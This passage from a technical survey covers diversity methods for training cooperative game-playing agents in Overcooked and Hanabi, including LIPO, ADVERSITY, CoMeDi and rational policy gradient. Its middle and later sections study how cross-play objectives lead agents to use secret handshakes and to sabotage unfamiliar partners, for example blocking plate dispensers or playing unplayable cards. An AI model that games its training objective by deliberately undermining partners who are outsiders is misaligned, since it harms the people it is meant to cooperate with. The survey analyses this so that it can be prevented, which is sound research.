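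$$\mathcal H(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)),\qquad \bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(a\mid s)$$

Suppose two agents each choose between the same two actions, the first agent with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the second with (0.1, 0.9). Their average policy is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of $\log 2$, or 0.69, while each agent's own policy has an entropy of 0.33. The table compares this pair with two pairs of identical agents.

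| The two policies | Entropy of the average policy | Original objective | Jensen–Shannon divergence of one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 | 1.20 | 0.37 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The entropy of the average policy rises when agents specialise in different actions, but also when they all act at random. Two agents that each specialise in a different action get the same score as two that both choose between those actions with equal probability, whereas the original objective scores the specialists much higher. Only the task reward discourages random behaviour, and only where randomness reduces the number of soups delivered.

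In training, each agent plays with a copy of itself and receives

$$r_t-\alpha\log\bar\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

This resembles the likelihood-based reward in reward switching, except that it uses the average of the whole population instead of one earlier policy. Zhao and colleagues set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.01 in four kitchens and 0.04 in Forced Coordination. If the population chose all six actions equally often, the bonus over a 400-step episode would total about 7 points at the lower weight and about 29 at the higher one, where it would exceed the 20 points for a soup.

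At the lower weight, the bonus changed the population's entropy modestly, from a 4 per cent fall in Coordination Ring to a 16 per cent rise in Counter Circuit. The higher weight raised entropy by half in Forced Coordination. In Counter Circuit, Zhao and colleagues found that entropy at the higher weight reached 1.791, almost exactly $\log 6$, which is the maximum for six actions and the entropy of agents that choose actions uniformly at random.

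### Practising with difficult partners

An average return can look good even if the cooperator fails with a few partners. Zhao and colleagues therefore make it practise more with the difficult ones. They rank the partners by the return the cooperator earns with them, from 1 for the highest return to $K$ for the lowest, and draw partner $k$ with probability

$$p_k=\frac{\mathrm{rank}_k^{\,3}}{\sum_j \mathrm{rank}_j^{\,3}}$$

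The 15 partners in the final population were the beginner, middle and best checkpoints of five agents. Under this rule, the most difficult partner appears in 23 per cent of episodes, compared with 7 per cent if all partners were equally likely.

However, a low return can mean either that the partner's convention is unfamiliar or that the partner lacks skill. If the five beginners always gave the lowest returns, the cooperator would spend 79 per cent of its episodes with them. Ranking partners by how far the cooperator fell short of the best possible return with each one would avoid this, but would require a best response to every partner.

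Zhao and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new partners. If a person's probability of every action is within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of some training partner's, the return is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$ times the cooperator's lowest return in training, where $T$ is the number of steps. Over 400 steps, a 1 per cent difference reduces the guaranteed return to 1.8 per cent of that lowest training return. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing about play with real people, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

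Paired with a human proxy, the method scored higher than self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and trajectory diversity in all five kitchens. Removing either the entropy bonus or the preference for difficult partners lowered its scores. In games with people recruited online, it had the highest average score across the kitchens, about the same as pairs of people playing together. In Coordination Ring, the agent delivered soup in either direction, depending on where the person stood.

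The comparison with Fictitious Co-Play was not entirely fair. Zhao and colleagues gave that method ten seeds, twice as many as their own, but Strouse and colleagues had used 32 and found that smaller populations scored lower. The result still shows that a diversity bonus can make a small population more useful. For trajectory diversity, Zhao and colleagues tried discounts of 0, 0.5 and 1 and reported the results for 1, which were the best, although trivial differences count most at that setting.

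### Skill, conventions and unfamiliar situations

A person who never fetches plates in Overcooked may be deliberately dividing the labour or may be unable to do the job. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, point out that an agent needs to know which, because this affects what work it can leave to its partner. They collected 225 recordings of play from 15 people and found that a single optimal plan often described the behaviour poorly. Comparing the recordings with several plausible plans improved their estimates of what a person could do.

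Partner populations can vary in skill and convention separately. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) uses a Jensen–Shannon objective to produce different styles of play and checkpoints to produce different levels of skill. Strouse and colleagues' results suggest that the checkpoints contribute more, at least with the human proxy. But an untrained partner also leaves plates in odd places and blocks doorways, so besides learning to help a weak cook, the cooperator encounters situations that two skilled agents would never reach.

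Gessler and colleagues built a small game that separates the effects of unfamiliar situations from those of conventions. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons, which lights one of two bulbs belonging to that button. Whichever button the player presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other. The second player could therefore understand every partner without any convention. Yet self-play agents failed with new partners, because each had learned to read only the bulbs its own partner used. An agent trained with a partner who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with everyone.

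An untrained checkpoint may play much the same role as that random partner, and so could the randomness that an entropy bonus encourages. Zhao and colleagues' better scores therefore don't establish that their population contained more conventions.

Some of the standard kitchens barely test conventions. Gessler and colleagues attribute the near-perfect cross-play in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages to the lack of other high-scoring strategies, and conclude that Overcooked is not a suitable test of zero-shot coordination. Their replacement, OvercookedV2, hides information such as the current recipe from some players. Training on varied situations alone is not enough to solve it.

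That conclusion applies to agents from separate runs of one algorithm, and people may follow conventions that none of those runs found. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* reports a user study in which people followed several conventions. The convention that ordinary self-play produces worked well in only half of the situations where the conventions called for different behaviour.

### How the methods did in later tests

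All three methods became standard baselines, with mixed results. In two-player Hanabi, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) reports cross-play scores of 15.95 for trajectory diversity and 20.09 for maximum entropy training, with five agents in each population. Self-play scored 3.96. Off-belief learning, which avoids conventions and needs no partner population, scored 23.80. Lupu and colleagues' score of 24.09 isn't comparable, because they started from Other-Play agents that already scored 23.65.

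Later methods also built on these diversity terms. Powell and colleagues trained their Overcooked populations with trajectory diversity and varied the reward weights between populations to add variety. But a diversity bonus can't help much if training fails to discover cooperation. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, found that MAPPO struggled to learn a simple assembly line in a kitchen with three cooks. They kept the entropy-style bonus but also rewarded agents for actions that made a teammate more likely to follow up usefully. Their agents did better than those trained with methods based on diversity alone, including in a study where each agent worked with two people.

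Teiletche and colleagues gave the earlier methods their hardest test, using scripted partners that each played a distinct role. They recorded each cooperator's reward with its worst partner, averaged over five runs. In Overcooked, this was 0.0 for Fictitious Co-Play and 2.3 for maximum entropy training. A method that trains partners to score badly with each other reached 11.2. Their own method, in which a language model describes different ways to play and writes a program for each, reached 31.2, although its runs varied widely.

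The cooperators' behaviour helps explain the low scores. With the four scripted partners, the Fictitious Co-Play agent never put an onion in a pot, and the maximum entropy agent did so only 0.2 times per episode on average. Both mostly collected and served soup, which is useful only if the partner fills the pots.

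## Training partners to fail with each other, and the sabotage that follows

Trajectory diversity and maximum entropy training reward cooks for acting differently, even when the difference doesn't matter to anyone working with them. A more direct way to test whether it matters is to pair cooks from different teams. If each team does well by itself but the mixed pairs do badly, the teams follow different conventions, and a cooperator needs practice with both. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* argues that if the mixed pairs also do well, the second team is redundant as a training partner.

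This turns cross-play into a diversity measure. Given an existing team $B$, a new team $A$ trains to maximise

$$J(\pi_A,\pi_A)-\lambda\,J(\pi_A,\pi_B)$$

The first term is the new team's self-play return, the second is the cross-play return, and $\lambda$ is the weight on cross-play.

Suppose there are two landmarks and the existing team always goes north. Each member of the new team independently goes north with probability $p$. They meet each other with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, and either of them meets a member of the old team with probability $p$. The objective is

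$$p^2+(1-p)^2-\lambda p$$

A team that always goes south scores 1, and one that always goes north scores $1-\lambda$. The gradient is $4p-2-\lambda$, so training leads south whenever $p$ starts below $0.5+\lambda/4$. This threshold is 0.5 without the penalty and 0.625 at $\lambda=0.5$. At $\lambda=2$ it reaches 1, so every start below 1 leads south. The penalty therefore enlarges the basin of attraction of going south, the solution that the first team missed.

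The weight also determines how far a new convention's return can fall below the existing one's. If the southern landmark gives a return of only $r$, going south scores higher than repeating the northern convention when $r>1-\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.25$, this holds for a return of 0.8 but not for 0.6.

Trivial differences barely raise the score under this objective. The cook who pauses for one step at the start still works well with the other team, so the cross-play penalty stays high. The same is true of the idle footballer.

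*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* tested the objective on the small game where training with a bonus for different actions almost always missed one of two conventions. Two players each choose left or right three times without seeing each other's choices. The easier convention fixes only two of the six choices, so random players reach it a quarter of the time. The harder one fixes all six, so they reach it once in 64 games. With a cross-play weight of 1, a second policy that repeats the easier convention earns nothing overall, and the second policy consistently learned the harder one.

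*Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) gives the measure some theoretical support. It proves that if an agent earns less than $1-\varepsilon$ times as much with one partner as with another, the two partners' policies must be more than $\varepsilon$ apart. For example, if an agent earns 200 with one partner and 150 with another, the partners' policies are more than 0.2 apart. The paper's method uses this result to produce new partners, training them to score badly with the current cooperator and well with their own teammates.

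The converse of the theorem is false, because different policies can be fully compatible. The theorem also does not specify how incompatible policies differ, so a policy that sabotages unfamiliar partners satisfies it too.

### LIPO and best-response diversity

The best-known version is LIPO, short for "learning incompatible policies", which Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023) introduced in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*. LIPO trains a whole population at once. Each team's penalty depends on its most compatible partner in the population:

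$$J(\pi_A,\pi_A)-\lambda\max_{B\ne A}J(\pi_A,\pi_B)$$

Using the maximum, not an average, stops copies from going unnoticed, as SIPO's separate constraints do.

Charakorn and colleagues tested LIPO on one-move matrix games and on a task in which two agents meet at one of four landmarks. It found more solutions than the methods they compared it with, including some that earn less reward than the best one. Together, four teams from a single run found all four landmarks. Because behaviours can differ and still be compatible, they also added a bonus for recognisable behaviour, based on random codes as in SMERL. This made the paths more varied but didn't change the number of landmarks found.

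In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, eight teams from one run came to prefer different dishes. One made chopped onion and another made a tomato and lettuce salad. But there was some overlap, with two teams preferring tomato and carrot salad and another two preferring chopped lettuce. Charakorn and colleagues report that cooperators trained with such populations were more robust.

Two partners can do badly together and still need the same response from a cooperator. Two cooks who only fetch onions do badly together, for example, but one good plating cook suits both. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues therefore look for partners that need different best responses (*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, 2023). Each partner trains to score well with its own designated teammate and badly with the teammates designated for the others.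 In the landmark task, each partner would ideally score 1 with its own teammate and 0 with the others' teammates. Rahman et al. found that cooperators trained with these partners did better with unfamiliar, near-optimal teammates than cooperators from methods that compare behaviour statistically.

This still doesn't guarantee that the population covers everything a cooperator needs. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) defines the target as the smallest set of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner. In one of its test games, that set has four policies, each heading for a different corner of a grid. The corners pay different amounts, and policies for different corners still earn something together. The paper compares this set with one that visits only two corners, each of them twice:

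| Set of four policies | LIPO objective with cross-play weight $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| Four different corners | $36-48\alpha$ |
| Two corners, each twice | $40-40\alpha$ |

The set with duplicates has the higher total self-play return and the lower total cross-play return, so the objective scores it above the full set at any positive weight. Best-response diversity gives the same wrong ranking. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* concludes that these diversity measures are heuristics without a good justification.

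### How policies learn to sabotage

A more serious problem is that the objective rewards a low cross-play return whatever its cause. Suppose both members of a new team start by taking a step back. Each then goes north, as the old team does, if its partner also stepped back, and walks away otherwise. This team earns 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play, the same as a team that simply goes south. The step back is a handshake, and walking away is sabotage, because the agent deliberately lowers the shared reward when its partner is an outsider.

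Sabotage can score higher than an honest alternative. If the southern landmark gives a reward of 0.9 and the handshake reduces the return by 0.02, the saboteurs score 0.98 and the honest team scores 0.9. The incentive is stronger in games with negative rewards, because a cross-play return of −1 adds $\lambda$ to the objective.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* gives an example from Overcooked. One cook puts a plate in an odd place, and in self-play its teammate picks the plate up. If the plate is still there a moment later, the first cook stops cooperating. Agents can also identify an outsider without a special signal, from any situation that arises in cross-play but not in self-play. Such a situation can appear as early as the second time step. Agents that play well together rarely reach most situations, so a policy can include this sabotage with almost no loss of reward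 in self-play.

Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that LIPO gives agents an incentive to act against anyone who behaves differently, which makes these agents unsuitable as partners for people. They expected a cooperator trained with such agents to learn to go along with whatever its partner was doing. But if the partner cooperates only after a handshake, the cooperator may mostly learn handshakes that no person will use.

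### Counting sabotage in Hanabi

Sabotage is fairly easy to count in Hanabi because hints sometimes show that a card can't be played. If an agent plays it anyway, the team loses one of its three lives, and losing all three ends the game with a score of 0.

In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) started from four existing agents and trained new ones to be incompatible with each. In their baseline, a simpler version of LIPO, the new agent played a quarter of its training games with the existing agent, with the sign of every reward reversed, and the rest with itself. The table compares this baseline with their method, ADVERSITY.

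| Existing agent | Baseline: self-play | Baseline: cross-play | Baseline: sabotages per game | ADVERSITY: self-play | ADVERSITY: cross-play | ADVERSITY: sabotages per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot, favours number hints | 23.86 | 0.00 | 2.36 | 24.22 | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot, favours colour hints | 23.90 | 0.01 | 1.14 | 24.03 | 2.98 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot, imitates people | 23.90 | 0.00 | 2.17 | 23.94 | 7.48 | 0.05 |
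| Off-belief learning agent | 23.82 | 0.00 | 2.04 | 24.11 | 9.07 | 0.09 |

Judged by self-play and cross-play alone, the baseline looks better, since its agents play well with themselves and score almost nothing with the agent they were meant to differ from. But the sabotage counts indicate that they get those low cross-play scores by sabotaging the game. An ordinary off-belief learning agent makes about 0.06 plays per game that count as sabotage in self-play, so ADVERSITY's rate is in line with normal mistakes and gambles. The baseline's lower figure with Color Bot is probably an undercount, because a colour hint seldom proves that a card is unplayable, and in those games the agent played cards it knew nothing about.

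The baseline agents also sabotaged games with agents they had never trained against, 1.57 times per game on average. The baseline agent trained against Rank Bot scored 1.09 with Color Bot, 0.80 with Clone Bot and 0.52 with the off-belief learning agent. The ADVERSITY agent trained against Rank Bot scored 19.84, 9.95 and 20.57 with the same partners. Its play was incompatible with Rank Bot's convention but worked tolerably with other partners, as one would expect from an agent with a different but reasonable style.

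### Removing the clue

ADVERSITY prevents sabotage by making self-play and cross-play look the same to the agent. It builds on off-belief learning. After each move in Hanabi, the algorithm samples possible values for the cards the agent can't see, based on what it has observed, and scores the move in that imagined game. The real game continues unchanged.

With probability $\lambda$, ADVERSITY samples the hidden cards as if the existing agent had made all the earlier moves. The existing agent then makes the next move, and the rewards count as negative. Otherwise, ADVERSITY samples the cards as if an earlier version of the new agent had made those moves, starting from the beliefs one would hold about a completely random player, and the rewards count as positive. The new agent sees the same history in both cases, so it can't cooperate in one and sabotage in the other. It has to find moves that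 its own team understands and the existing agent misreads.

Cui and colleagues trained seven levels of each agent, each building on the one below. The probability $\lambda$ starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.08 per level until it reaches 0. With $\lambda$ at 0, the top levels have no incentive to differ from the original agent, but they stay incompatible with it because they inherit the conventions of the lower levels. The new agents trained to differ from Rank Bot consistently used colour hints to mark playable cards.

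Separate runs of the method often produced the same new convention. Three separately trained adversaries of Rank Bot averaged 24.09 with each other, compared with 0.64 for the baseline. Cui and colleagues count this agreement as an advantage, because an arbitrary private code would be a poor test of anyone's ability to cooperate. The agreement was weaker for the off-belief learning agent, whose adversaries averaged only 8.33 with each other.

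ADVERSITY needs too much computation for large populations to be practical. It also needs a turn-based game with hidden information. Cooks in the standard Overcooked kitchens see everything, so ADVERSITY has no hidden facts to reinterpret. If a plate lies somewhere that self-play never puts it, no imagined history can make that position consistent with self-play.

### Mixed play

CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, makes those odd situations part of self-play. It trains policies one after another, and to the usual two kinds of game it adds a third, called mixed play:

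1. Choose a random time step in the episode.
2. Until then, take each cook's action at random from either the new policy or its most compatible earlier policy. Nothing from this part enters the training data.
3. From then on, let the new policy control both cooks, and reward them as in ordinary self-play.

With $\pi^*$ as the most compatible earlier policy and $J_M$ as the return from the second part of these games, the new policy maximises

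$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\lambda J(\pi_n,\pi^*)+\beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*)$$

A cook that finds the plate untouched may now be playing with an outsider, or it may be in a mixed-play game where its own teammate has just taken over, in which case sabotage would lose reward.

A rough calculation shows how large $\beta$ has to be to discourage sabotage. Suppose the handshake fails in every cross-play game and in a share $q$ of mixed-play games, and the cooks could still earn $R$ after it fails. Sabotage then gains $\lambda R$ from cross-play and loses $\beta qR$ from mixed play, so it is a net gain only if $\lambda>\beta q$. With the paper's suggested weights of 0.5 for cross-play and 1 for mixed play, sabotage would still be a net gain if the handshake failed in fewer than half of the mixed-play games.

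The paper tests this in Balance Beam, a game on a line of five positions. Two players move at the same time, and each must move one or two positions. Landing together earns a point, landing apart brings a small penalty, and stepping off the line brings a penalty and ends the game. A game lasts two moves, so the best score is 2. The first policy found in training scored 1.368 with a scripted partner that favours moving right and 0.384 with one that favours moving left. A useful second policy would score well with the partner that favours moving left.

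| Mixed-play weight $\beta$ | Self-play | Cross-play with first policy | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Score with left-leaning partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

The policy with the lowest cross-play score, and so the most "diverse" by this measure, was the one that sometimes jumped off the line. It also lost points with its own teammate. Too much mixed play was a problem too, because at a weight of 1 the second policy followed the same path as the first in 24 per cent of games.

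Mixed play works because repeating a handshake takes time away from the task. It fails if agents can signal without losing time or reward, because they can then perform a new handshake at every step and recognise each other after the switch. The paper suggests removing such signals from the environment or penalising their use. It offers no guarantee that the resulting policies are good, and a later method, rational policy gradient, is based on the argument that mixing states is not enough.

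### CoMeDi with human players

The researchers then trained populations of eight policies in two Overcooked kitchens and built a cooperator from each population. Twenty-five people recruited online played 40-second games with each cooperator and with a self-play agent. The table gives the average number of soups, with the agents' self-play scores for comparison.

| Agent | Coordination Ring, with people | Cramped Room, with people | Coordination Ring, self-play |
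|---|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 | 5.36 |
| Cross-play penalty without mixed play | 2.48 | 4.28 | 3.06 |
| Bonus for different actions | 2.24 | 3.36 | 1.90 |
| Self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 | 3.47 |

CoMeDi beat every other agent in both kitchens by a statistically significant margin. In Coordination Ring it also did slightly better ($p=0.045$) than an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25 with a separate group of eight people.

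The absence of sabotage may not explain the result. These cooperators learned partly by copying games that each policy had played with itself, so they would have copied any handshakes but never the sabotage that follows a failed one. The last column suggests another explanation, because the CoMeDi agent was much better at Coordination Ring even with a copy of itself. The policies it learned from were also better, earning between 4.92 and 5.99, compared with 2.75 to 4.56 for the policies trained without mixed play. Mixed play starts self-play from a wide range of situations, much like the stored situations that closed part of the cross-play gap in *OvercookedV2*, and that could help the agent play with people whether or not it removes the handshakes.

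There is better evidence that the variety in the population was useful. The researchers trained a classifier to estimate which of the eight conventions best matched each situation in the human games. In Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the convention from ordinary self-play, three mostly followed another, and two mostly followed a third. Nobody kept to one convention throughout. In Cramped Room, nobody mostly followed the self-play convention. This may be another sign of across-run collapse, since separately trained agents work together almost perfectly there. Or it may only mean that several compatible conventions fit the same behaviour and the classifier had to pick one.

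Tests with simulated partners in the other kitchens gave mixed results. In Asymmetric Advantages, CoMeDi delivered 2.94 soups when paired with an agent trained on human data, while the plain self-play agent delivered 4.52. The CoMeDi cooperator also had no memory, so it could drop a convention it had established with a person. In Cramped Room, some agents picked up an onion and then stood still if the person didn't fetch a plate.

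### Simulating the mixed states

CoMeDi requires many games in the real environment because every new policy has to play self-play, cross-play and mixed-play games there. In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) replace mixed play with simulation. They store situations from self-play and cross-play, then start simulated self-play games from each one. This method can use every step of a cross-play game as a starting point, whereas CoMeDi gets only one starting point from each mixed-play game and discards everything before it.

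The sabotage test used the four-landmark task from the LIPO experiments, with an added boundary. An agent that crosses the boundary ends the episode, which gives saboteurs an easy way to ruin a game. The simulation used the exact rules of movement. Each method trained eight agents, and the measure of sabotage was how often an agent's cross-play games with earlier agents ended early.

| Method | Cross-play games ending early | Self-play return | Cross-play return |
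|---|---|---|---|
| LIPO | 59% | 2.12 | −130.65 |
| CoMeDi | 9% | 30.67 | −114.01 |
| Simulated states | 1.1% | 21.50 | −114.50 |

LIPO again had the lowest cross-play return and the most sabotage. CoMeDi failed only with its later agents. The first six never left the area, but the seventh did in 17.5 per cent of games and the eighth in 57 per cent. There are only four landmarks, so the later agents had no new one to find, and that is when sabotage is most attractive compared with legitimate strategies.

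The comparison may be unfair to CoMeDi. Loo and colleagues gave mixed play half the weight of cross-play, while the original paper recommends giving it twice the weight of cross-play. By the rough calculation above, the objective would reward sabotage at their setting no matter how often mixed play contained a failed handshake. The simulated method also had a lower self-play return than CoMeDi. Still, simulating from every stored state clearly removed most of the sabotage that LIPO produced.

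In Overcooked, the algorithm may not have access to the exact rules, so the full method learns a world model, a network that predicts the next observation and reward from the cooks' actions. Training this model with the first agent takes 20 to 80 million steps, but training each later agent takes only 2 to 6 million. In each round of training, LIPO collects a batch of games for every agent already in the population, and CoMeDi collects one batch more than LIPO. The world-model method collects a single batch regardless of population size.

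Its teams delivered an average of 12.4 soups in self-play and 0.4 in cross-play across the five standard kitchens. CoMeDi's averages were 9.4 and 2.8, and LIPO's were 9.0 and 1.3. Loo and colleagues read the wider gap as evidence of diversity, but saboteurs would also produce a gap like this, and they measured sabotage only in the landmark task.

The same question applies to ROTATE, a regret-based method also from 2025. As Loo and colleagues describe it, ROTATE keeps generating partners with which the cooperator has high regret, meaning that the cooperator's return is far below the best possible. A partner that cooperates only after a handshake would qualify, since it does well with its own teammate and badly with the cooperator. ROTATE also samples games that begin in self-play and switch to cross-play, the opposite order from mixed play. Loo and colleagues did not test ROTATE for sabotage.

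They trained cooperators with memory on partners from LIPO, CoMeDi and their own world-model method, and tested each with new partners from all three. The LIPO-trained cooperator averaged 5.7 soups, the CoMeDi-trained one 5.1 and the world-model one 5.8. Even with new CoMeDi partners, the LIPO-trained cooperator did slightly better than the CoMeDi-trained one, at 6.4 soups against 6.3. In games with 40 people, all three cooperators scored about the same. The world-model cooperator's score varied least with how often people fetched plates or how much they moved, but most with how often they picked up onions.

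These results don't reproduce the large advantage that mixed play had in the earlier human study. This may be because the cooperators differed. CoMeDi's cooperator had no memory and depended on the quality of the games it copied. An agent with memory that practises directly with its partners may learn to work around a saboteur, or to ignore it and learn from the rest of the population.

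## Rational policy gradient: requiring every partner to play sensibly

ADVERSITY and CoMeDi try to prevent sabotage by removing the clues that tell an agent whether it is playing with its own team. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents can sabotage without such clues. An agent only needs an action that is slightly worse with its own teammate and much worse with everyone else.

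### Sabotage in a game with one move

In their example game, one player picks a row, the other picks a column at the same time, and both receive the payoff.

| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Lauffer and colleagues use the term "adversarial diversity" for training two teams to score well in self-play and badly in cross-play. Cross-play has a weight of $\lambda$, which they set to 0.25 in their experiments.

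| The two teams | Self-play | Cross-play | Score at $\lambda=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with C, and B with F | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A with D, and B with E | 0.9 | −1 | 1.15 |

The second pair of teams earns 0.1 less in self-play but lowers cross-play by 1, so it scores higher whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.1. But D is never a sensible choice, because C earns more whichever action the partner plays: 1 rather than 0.9 against A, and 0 rather than −1 against B. F beats E in the same way.

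Mixed play can't prevent this in a game with one move, because the new policy has to take over before that move, which makes mixed play the same as self-play. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that CoMeDi and ADVERSITY would both end with the two sabotaging teams. This conclusion is slightly too strong for CoMeDi, which trains its policies in turn and would start with an honest team, such as A with C. But at CoMeDi's suggested weights, the second team would still gain slightly from sabotage, scoring 2.05 by playing B with E instead of 2.00 by playing B with F.

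### The rationality constraint

Lauffer and colleagues let a policy pursue diversity, or any other objective $O_i$, only if it is a best response to at least one possible partner:

$$\max_{\pi_i}\ O_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_i\in\mathrm{BR}(\pi')\ \text{ for some partner policy }\pi'$$

$\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'$, where $\pi'$ can be any policy, including one outside the population. In the example, C is the best response to A, and F is the best response to B. The constraint rules out D and E because they are not best responses to A, B or any mixture of the two. The best remaining choice is A with C and B with F, which scores 1, while two copies of the same team would score 0.75.

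Unlike a floor on return, this constraint allows conventions with low payoffs. Hunting hare is a best response to a partner who hunts hare, and going to a landmark worth 0.9 is a best response to a partner who always goes there. But the constraint excludes clumsy partners, because an untrained cook's random play is not a best response to anyone. Strouse and colleagues' cooperators benefited a lot from practising with such partners.

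The constraint also depends only on the return over a whole game with the chosen partner, so it doesn't cover what a policy would do in situations that never arise with that partner. For example, the saboteurs who step back before going north, and walk away from anyone who doesn't, still satisfy the constraint. Each is a best response to a teammate that requires the same handshake, because the handshake never fails between them. Training therefore has to discourage them in some other way.

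### Learning through a manipulator

Rational policy gradient builds the constraint into training, because testing it directly would require a search over all possible partners. Each policy in the population, called a base agent, trains to maximise its own reward with a partner called a manipulator. The manipulator trains on the diversity objective, which depends on how the base agents score when playing with copies of themselves and with each other. The manipulator doesn't play in those games, so it can affect the objective only by changing what its base agent learns.

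One update has five steps:

1. Copy the base agents.
2. Let each copy play with its manipulator and update the copy to earn more reward. Repeat this for a set number of lookahead steps.
3. Let the updated copies play with themselves and with each other, and compute the diversity objective.
4. Adjust each manipulator in the direction that would have made the copies score higher on that objective.
5. Update the real base agents once, each with its own manipulator.

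After training, the manipulators are discarded.

Step 4 needs a gradient that passes through the base agent's own learning. If $\theta$ and $\theta^M$ are the parameters of a base agent and its manipulator, $U$ is their reward together and $\alpha$ is the step size, then one lookahead step gives

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta U(\theta,\theta^M),\qquad \frac{\partial O}{\partial\theta^M}=\frac{\partial O}{\partial\theta'}\cdot\alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 U}{\partial\theta\,\partial\theta^M}$$

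The second derivative says how a change in the manipulator's behaviour would change the base agent's next update.

In the game with two landmarks, suppose the base agent goes north with probability $p$ and its manipulator with probability $m$. They meet with probability $pm+(1-p)(1-m)$, so the base agent's gradient is $2m-1$, and one step takes it to $p'=p+\alpha(2m-1)$. If the other team always goes north, the derivative of the diversity objective with respect to $p'$ is $4p'-2-\lambda$. At $p'=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.25$ this is −0.25, so the manipulator's gradient is $-0.5\alpha$ and it goes south more often. Once $m$ is below 0.5, the base agent also earns more by going south. The manipulator can't make the base agent walk away from both landmarks, because walking away never earns more than going to one of them.

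More lookahead steps let the manipulator account for the agents' later reactions. Lauffer and colleagues show this in a game where an adversary tries to lower a victim's reward. Both players get 1 if their actions match and 0 if they don't, but the adversary also has a third action that makes both lose 1 whatever the victim does. An ordinary adversary always takes the third action, so the victim learns nothing. Under the rationality constraint, the adversary has to try for a mismatch instead, and the victim's best defence is to mix its two actions evenly, which guarantees an average reward of 0.5. This balance is unstable, but training settled on it with enough lookahead steps.

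### Practice with the real partners

A base agent that trained only with its manipulator might behave senselessly with another base agent because the situations were new to it. The manipulators could then lower cross-play scores without finding a new convention. To prevent this, the base agents also train with each other, which Lauffer and colleagues call partner-play. It has a weight of 0.1 in Overcooked and Hanabi.

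Partner-play should also discourage handshakes, because an agent that stops cooperating with other base agents loses reward in these games. But it rewards agents for cooperating with the policies they are supposed to differ from. Partner-play weights of 0.05 to 0.1 were better for finding different strategies, and 0.1 to 0.2 for training robust agents. If the weight is too high, the manipulators lose all influence.

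ROTATE, the regret-based method mentioned earlier, instead measures regret separately in each state to reduce the incentive for sabotage, according to *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for teamwork with unfamiliar partners. If a partner refuses to cooperate with anyone after a failed handshake, even its ideal teammate would get a low return. The cooperator's regret from that point is therefore small, and the partner gains little by refusing.

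### Cramped Room

The clearest comparison comes from Cramped Room, the smallest of the standard Overcooked kitchens. The last column applies the diversity objective to the published scores.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play minus a quarter of cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 | 239.7 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 | 219.5 |
| Adversarial diversity with rational policy gradient | 240 | 240 | 180 |

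The rational agents are the least diverse as measured by the objective alone. But Lauffer and colleagues watched the games and saw that agents from the other two methods blocked the plate dispenser in cross-play so that their partner couldn't finish a soup. They conclude that this kitchen has very little genuine diversity and that agents score badly together only if training rewards sabotage. Gessler and colleagues had reached a similar view of this kitchen.

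Another experiment in the same paper complicates this. Lauffer and colleagues took a self-play agent that scored 240 with itself in Cramped Room and used a manipulator to train an attacker against it. The pair scored 4.6. The self-play agent's strategy relied on both cooks moving clockwise round each other, but the attacker moved anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way. The attack succeeded in only two of five runs, with scores of 4.6 and 15.1, according to an earlier version of the paper.

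So there are at least two incompatible ways to move around this kitchen, clockwise and anticlockwise, if both cooks are inflexible. A team using either one could satisfy the constraint. If the two teams each earned 240 in self-play and about 5 when paired with each other, they would score about 239 on the diversity objective, far above the 180 that the rational agents reached. Training evidently didn't find this solution, perhaps because partner-play rewarded the agents for making way for each other. The cross-play score of 240 is good evidence that the agents didn't sabotage each other, but weaker evidence that the kitchen has no other conventions.

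### The coin game

Different conventions are easier to see in STORM, a grid game with red and green coins. Two agents collect coins, and when they meet, the game draws one coin at random from each agent's collection. Both earn 1 if the colours match and nothing if they don't.

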